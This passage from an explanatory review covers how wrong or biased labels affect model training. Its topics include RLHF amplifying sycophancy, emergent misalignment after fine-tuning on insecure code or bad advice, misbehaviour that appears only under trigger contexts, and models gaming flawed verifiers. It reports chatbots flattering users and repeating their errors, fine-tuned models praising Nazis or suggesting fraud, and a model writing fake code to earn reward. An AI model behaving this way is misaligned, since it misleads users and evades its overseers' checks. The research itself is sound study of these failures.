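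*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most direct test with human labels. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

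The researchers then trained the same network on other labels to find out why.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

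The random labels contained nothing to learn except that "more sad" was slightly more common, so the network gave that answer every time. When nearly all the labels were correct, the network could learn from the faces, and its bias toward "more sad" did not grow. Labels from people fell between these two cases. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) had already shown mathematically that when the features separate the classes poorly, even the most accurate possible classifier may predict the more common class more often than it occurs.

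Random errors can therefore do harm even though they favour neither answer. They weaken the evidence in the labels, so a small systematic bias has more influence on the model. The experiment did not compare groups of people, but a similar bias against one group could grow in the same way if that group's labels were noisy.

However, networks do not always choose the more likely label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled 30% of the cats in a set of photographs "object", then trained a network to sort the photographs into animals and objects until it had memorised every label. It then classified about 30% of new cats as objects, which fits Liu's assumption that such a network copies the error rate in its labels. The network can label some cats differently from others because no two photographs are alike, but a network would have to give applicants with identical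 records the same answer.

Unequal error rates can even reduce bias by some measures. In one experiment, Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to sort them into low and high numbers. They switched 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours differed clearly in accuracy, but a shared network did about equally well on both, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red labels. These errors went in both directions and left most green labels correct. If annotators consistently mark down one group, cleaner labels for the other group will not necessarily correct the error.

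*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses that kind of error and proves that a fairness rule can sometimes undo it. Among applicants labelled "approve", the classifier must approve the same share in each group, so it cannot approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Approving everyone in both groups matches 52.5% of the labels and approving nobody matches 47.5%, so the classifier approves everyone, as it would have with correct labels. But if the annotators had rejected more than a third of the deserving applicants in B, most labels would have been "reject", and the same rule would have led the classifier to reject everyone in both groups.

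## How training on human preferences magnifies raters' leanings

Training a chatbot on raters' preferences to make it helpful can magnify those preferences, much as a cutoff can turn a slight difference between two groups' labels into an absolute one. If raters choose one kind of answer slightly more often than another, the finished chatbot may give that kind of answer nearly every time. Much of the research on this effect concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong.

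### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from preference labels, the raters' choices between pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to these labels, so that it gives any answer a score, r. The usual method assumes that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often as the difference in scores grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952,

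P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one unit higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these win rates fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checks instead of a reward model. Developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, because otherwise it could drift into odd text that scores well. The optimisation strength, β, sets how much the reward counts relative to this penalty.

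### How a slight leaning grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what this training does to a chatbot's answers. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer becomes

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

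where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user is mistaken, and 30% of the original model's answers agree with the mistake while the rest correct it. Suppose also that every agreeing answer scores one unit more than every correcting answer, which is the gap a reward model would learn if raters preferred the agreeing answer 73% of the time. At strength 1, the agreeing answers have a total weight of 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.7 for the correcting answers, so the agreeing share rises to 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%. At strength 2, it rises to about 76%.

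| Share of answers that agree before training | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |

A model that starts out evenly split matches the raters' 73% at strength 1 and exceeds it at higher strengths. As the strength increases further, the model gets closer to always giving the kind of answer that scores higher, as it would with a cutoff.

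Shapira and colleagues also proved a general result that does not require all agreeing answers to have the same score. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the share that agrees = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the original model's answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the others. If p is the share that agreed before training, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between those two averages. In the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52 = 0.24, the rise of 24 percentage points from 30% to 54%.

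The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost always corrects the mistake, so training barely changes how often that model agrees unless the training is strong. In the table, a model that agrees 1% of the time reaches only 7% at strength 2 but 60% at strength 5.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward model learns the gap from the raters. Shapira and colleagues showed that the comparisons that matter are those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If this average is positive and the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers will score higher on average, and weak optimisation will make the language model more sycophantic.

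Even if raters usually prefer agreement, training on their preferences doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Suppose the model has ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of raters preferring agreement is slightly negative, because the tenth answer's large negative value outweighs the nine small positive ones. Very weak optimisation would therefore make the model a little less sycophantic. At strength 1, however, the nine better answers would have more effect than the tenth, and a model that started at 30% agreement would rise to about 37%.

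Real reward models don't reproduce raters' choices exactly. A further proof covers this case, but only when the leaning is large compared with the reward model's error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the proof applies only when raters' average leaning is equivalent to choosing agreement at least 56% of the time.

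Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared misconceptions would have the strongest effect when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this. Strain that raters have in common (rater state bias) could also shift their choices.

### Testing the predicted direction

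Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken user to factual questions from existing test sets. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

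The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, but the rest gave the language model an incentive to repeat the user's mistake.

The researchers tested whether this gap predicted how optimisation would change the answers. They used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Across all the prompts, the language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

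These results fit the theory, but the selection test was likely to succeed because the researchers used reward scores both to group the prompts and to pick the winning answers. The test also doesn't show that raters caused the gaps, since the researchers did not examine the preference labels behind these reward models.

The mathematics assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Developers have limited data, and their models have limited capacity. Training may stop well short of the optimum or exploit mistakes in the reward model, and either could change the size or even the direction of the effect.

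### Do raters really prefer agreement?

The earlier evidence about raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it had not seen.

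Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare corrections gave no explanation, so this figure does not measure sycophancy alone. When the correction explained the user's error, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections,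 but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, so some may have been unable to tell which answer was true.

As reinforcement learning continued, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. However, best-of-N selection with the same reward model made another model less likely to repeat such mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

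Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong, which a simple count of agreement cannot do. They had an AI model judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. They used this method on HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows how often raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user minus how often they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

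| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore reasonable, since raters should favour answers that confirm a valid claim. When the claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned strongly towards agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

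Optimisation could magnify even a modest leaning. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If they had the same leaning when users were wrong, Shapira's formula predicts that a model's rate of agreeing with those users would rise from 30% to about 38% at an optimisation strength of 1, and to more than 70% at a strength of 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these preference labels, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

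### Sycophancy without human raters

Training on preferences can also make a chatbot more sycophantic even when no person has compared the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user push back. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

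That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For about half the pairs, the developers treated a large model's answer as the better one and a small model's as the worse. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Only 4% of the examples contained more than one exchange with the user, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the assistant wrongly gave in to pressure.

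The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user pushed back. Training only on the two models' answers, with the large model's counted as better, produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the difference between the two models caused the change. Training on the better answers alone caused less than half of the rise seen with direct preference optimization (DPO).

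Instructions to an AI judge can have a similar, smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained some copies of a small language model with judges that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and others with judges that rewarded the opposite. One judge was instructed to reward "social harmony", which included avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 10 training steps, the first set of models agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was about 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

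A chatbot can also become more sycophantic after training ends. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across 14 models. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its raters wanted flattery.

### Lists, jargon and length

Raters also prefer certain styles. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

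The researchers then wrote new pairs that differed mainly in one trait, such as formatting or jargon, and had people and reward models judge them. The reward models scored the formatted answer higher in 89.5% of pairs. The increase from 65.5% is weak evidence of a fault in the reward models, because the pairs were different and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the new ones. The evidence is stronger for jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The reward models and people had similar preferences about agreement with the user.

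The evidence on length has become less clear. In human comparisons examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model gave wordy maths answers higher scores, while leading newer ones can overcorrect and give them lower scores.

A developer can try to remove a leaning by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In the example of the mistaken user, a penalty of one unit for agreement would keep the share at 30%. But the penalty may replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small language model for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended trivia questions wrong. Neither the added confidence nor the extra errors occurred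 when they trained the model without the penalty. The penalised model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed both problems.

### How noisy preference labels are

Random errors in preference labels would weaken a leaning without reversing it. Suppose raters would choose agreement 73% of the time, but 39% of their labels are flipped at random. Agreement would then win about 55% of comparisons, and the reward gap would shrink from one unit to about 0.2. The same errors would also weaken the raters' preference for accurate answers.

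For *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on several public datasets. Cleanlab is a program that finds doubtful labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples (39%) in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, where people had scored individual answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

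Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged labels, so these percentages are not measured error rates. When Northcutt and colleagues flagged labels in a similar way, only about half turned out to be wrong. Pan's method also scores each answer separately, while an HH-RLHF label records only which of two answers was better. A good answer can lose to an excellent one, and a program that scores the good answer alone may flag its "rejected" label as a mistake. The program could also miss a bias that most raters share. The 39% is therefore a reason to recheck the dataset or to use a training method that corrects for noise.

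A more direct way to find unreliable judgements is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated or very similar items in two datasets of human ratings. In one, PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of cases. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that people often have no real preference about such an exchange but give a score because the task requires one.

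The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Their inconsistency went together with a more permissive view of harm, so it was not simply random error.

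To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count, 17 prompts changed verdict when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Some verdicts were evidently so close that almost any change of raters could reverse them.

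The more consistent raters were not necessarily right, either. Prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful person's ratings should vary too. The raters also judged single prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Removing them would make the remaining labels stricter about harm on average, and a model trained on those labels could learn that leaning too.

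## Wrong answers in the training of language models

Besides preference labels, developers train language models on answers that are supposed to be correct. These answers are also labels and can be wrong. Developers use them in two main ways. In fine-tuning, an already trained model learns to reproduce example answers, such as a reply to a medical question. In reinforcement learning with recorded answers, the model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that match the recorded ones.

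### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds the condition that the change must be more than a loss of ability, since a model that has only become less competent may also give harmful answers.

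*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

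Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned replies, while training on the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misaligned replies appeared once 25% of the answers (1,500) were wrong. With insecure code, they appeared only at 75% (4,500), and the effect was mild. These figures are not safe limits. The researchers point out that attackers who poison training data have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

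A warning sign appeared inside the model at a much lower share of wrong answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, or features, some of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers (300) were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned replies in the tests.

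This feature is central to their explanation. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes such advice more likely. One such change is to strengthen a character who would give bad advice, which affects the model's replies on every subject.

The best evidence comes from experiments on the feature itself. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned replies, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned copies, the misbehaviour declined. They had rewarded another OpenAI model for insecure code, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. But they found nine other features that influenced misalignment, and they do not fully understand how these work together.

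The damage was easy to reverse, at least on the main test. After the researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after five times as much training.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

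Mixing good data with bad may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned replies to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

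The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's replies to eight standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 25% of the replies were misaligned. The rate was still 22% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the examples.

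Adding good data afterwards worked better but did not remove the problem completely. After 10,000 helpful examples, the insecure-code model gave misaligned replies 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled code, about ten times as often as when it did not. The original GPT-4o never did so. A developer who tested the model only with the standard questions would probably have concluded that it was fixed.

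A classifier can learn a wrong rule for tigers in long grass and still label other tigers correctly, and something similar may be happening here. All the poisonous recipes contained fish and none of the harmless ones did, so no good example contradicted the bad ones. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, good and bad answers were given to the same kinds of question, so the model had no obvious way to separate them. This could explain why their model misbehaved on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code while Dubiński's did not with 90%. The two teams also used different questions and scoring rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

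### Why these are not ordinary slips

The errors in these experiments were deliberate and consistent, because the researchers either instructed a model to write bad answers or selected insecure code. The results show what systematic error can do to a language model, but not how many ordinary slips it can tolerate. An annotator who misreads one medical question in 20 would not produce 300 pieces of subtly harmful advice in the same style.

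The effect of training on an answer also seems to depend on what the answer implies about the person giving it. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models behaved normally on standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of the replies were misaligned. An honest mistake is weaker evidence of bad intent than a hidden security flaw, so training on honest mistakes may be less likely to strengthen a malicious character in the model, though none of these experiments tested that.

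Models also differ in their susceptibility to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It occurred mainly in very large models. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because in an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, a model less than a tenth as large as those two gave misaligned replies 40% of the time.

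### Rewarding a match with the recorded answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem. A checking program, or verifier, gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the verifier usually runs tests instead. A widely used method then compares the attempts with one another:

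advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts match the record, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two matching attempts get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the record contains 15. If none of the eight attempts ends in 15, they all get a reward of 0, no attempt beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If two attempts end in 15, training makes that mistake more likely and correct solutions less likely. A wrong label therefore misleads the model only if the model can produce the same wrong answer. A classifier lacks this protection because every wrong label trains it towards the wrong answer.

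Yang, Zhu and colleagues compared the two situations in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). They trained a small version of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems. In some runs they replaced correct answers with text the model was unlikely to write, and in others with wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8 before training.

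| Share of recorded answers that were wrong | Answers the model was unlikely to give | Wrong answers the model had given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 10% of the training answers were wrong, the model's own mistakes did about as much harm as three times as many unlikely wrong answers. When 90% were wrong, training on its own mistakes left the model worse than before. It still improved considerably when the wrong answers were unlikely ones, although only 80 problems had a correct answer on record.

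### Three verdicts on wrong answers

Three studies from spring 2026 appear to conflict on how much error this kind of training can tolerate. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) titled their paper *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated 30% wrong answers in most settings and 70% in some.

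| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of error | Recorded answers replaced with a model's own wrong answers | Test results flipped at random, with new flips each time | Recorded answers replaced with the model's most common wrong answer |
| Tasks | Mathematics | Short Python programs | Mathematics, science and graph puzzles |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion parameters) | Qwen3, GLM4 and Llama 3.1 (4 to 9 billion) | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 (1.5 to 8 billion) |
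| Measure | Accuracy of one answer per problem | Average share of tests passed | Average accuracy over 16 attempts |
| Result | 1.5 points lost at 10% error and 9.8 at 100% | Under 1 point lost up to 20% error and about 2 at 30% | Close to error-free training up to 30%; Qwen still improved at 70% in mathematics and science |

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues flipped the results of all attempts at a problem together, with probability p, and made a new random draw each time the problem came up. On average this multiplies the advantages by 1 − 2p, the same factor by which random flips weaken a classifier's labels. At 20% error, the average training signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. But a wrong recorded answer is the same every time the model returns to the problem, so repetition does not cancel it out.

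Flipping all the attempts together was also one of the milder kinds of error in that study. At a rate of 10%, it left Qwen3's final score at 0.883, against 0.884 without errors. Flipping each test result separately reduced the score to 0.852, though this figure comes from only two training runs. The main result is uncertain too, since the data at 20% error are compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold or shown that models tolerate persistent errors.

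In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this difference between random flips and a model's own mistakes to reconcile the first two conclusions. The difference does not explain the third, because Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own mistakes. For each altered problem, they took 96 of the model's attempts and recorded the most common wrong answer, which is probably the one the model is most likely to repeat.

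The choice of model does not fully explain the conflicting results either. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once half the answers were wrong. In mathematics, Llama learned wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. After further training on mathematical text and worked solutions, it could learn even when 70% of the answers were wrong, which is good evidence that earlier training affects tolerance. But Zhu and Kang used a mathematical version of Qwen on mathematics, the combination that should have tolerated wrong answers best.

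More likely, the two teams meant different things by tolerance. Zhu and Kang counted any measurable loss compared with correct data as harm, and they found a loss of only 1.5 points at 10% error. Rahman and colleagues describe results at up to 30% error as "close" to those with correct answers, and report that Qwen still improved on its starting point at 70% error. A model can improve a great deal and still score several points lower than it would have if trained on correct answers.

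Some of the answers labelled wrong may also have been right. Zhu and Kang rechecked an earlier dataset of "incorrect" answers and removed 16.4% of it, because the checking program had rejected correct answers in an unfamiliar form or the record listed only one of several valid solutions. Rahman and colleagues used a similar program to identify wrong answers and do not describe rechecking them. If the same share of their "wrong" answers were right, a nominal error rate of 70% would really be about 59%.

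Qwen's scores on some tests may be inflated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math, given the first 60% of each problem in a popular mathematics test, reproduced the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen the test during its original training. In another study, random rewards raised its score on that test by 21 points, compared with 29 points from correct rewards. Improvement on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from the answers it was given. Prior exposure to the tests cannot explain all the results, since Zhu and Kang also found losses on newer tests.

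The difference in error type explains much of the gap between Zhu and Kang's results and those of Plesner and colleagues. Different standards of success probably explain much of the gap between Zhu and Kang's results and those of Rahman and colleagues. Nobody has yet run the three kinds of test on the same model and problems, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

### When the error rate is a poor guide

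A verifier can also err when the recorded answer is right, and a few systematic errors can do more harm than many random ones. For *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals. Randomly rejecting half of the correct answers mostly slowed learning. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with it and stopped improving at a mediocre level.

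The number of mistakes a verifier made did not predict the outcome. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and another accepted errors in only one of those directions. The second made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. A third verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

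Persistent mistakes are not always dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some faulty programs. This inflated the rewards during training, but the model did no worse on new problems. They conclude that the greatest danger comes from wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. The evidence is narrow, because of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

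### Mistakes that people made

Most of these errors were artificial, but Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries that answer them. For 600 examples, one researcher corrected each query and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372 (62%), far more than the average of about 3% that Northcutt and colleagues found in their test sets. There are many ways to get a query wrong, because writing one requires understanding both the question and the structure of the database.

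The researchers trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separate set of questions whose errors other people had already corrected. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples. This is the most direct evidence here about ordinary human error, and it comes from much larger models than the other experiments. But it covers only one error rate, so it cannot show how much harm a few per cent of such mistakes would do. The researchers also tried a training method meant to compensate for random errors, but it did not consistently improve accuracy when they used it with the original examples.

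## How shared models and feedback loops spread errors

If many employers use the same model to assess applicants, a single misjudgement can get an applicant rejected by all of them, whereas an applicant misjudged by one recruiter loses only one job. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or on models built from the same parts. A model's errors can also return as training data, because people post its answers online, approve them as labels or gradually come to make judgements that match its outputs.

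### Ten employers and one good applicant

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten reject the applicant with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one model that gives them all the same result for each applicant, all ten reject the applicant one time in five. The expected number of rejections is 10 × 0.2 = 2 in both cases, so checking each employer's error rate separately would not distinguish them.

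Most good applicants also do better when employers share a model. With ten employers, 80% of good applicants get offers from all ten, compared with only 11% when the employers decide independently. The number of rejections is the same, but sharing concentrates them on fewer applicants.

Employers who buy different models can still get close to the second case. Suppose every model misreads the résumés of the same 5% of good applicants and rejects them, and the models' other mistakes are independent. Each employer still rejects 20% of good applicants, but about 5% are now rejected by all ten. The correlation between any two models' errors is only about 0.21, which might seem too low to worry about.

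### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

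These figures may make the models look more alike than they are. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, so people might converge on it too. And if the answer key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to share an error.

Voting does little to remove errors that models share. On a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

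Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. With k models and an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

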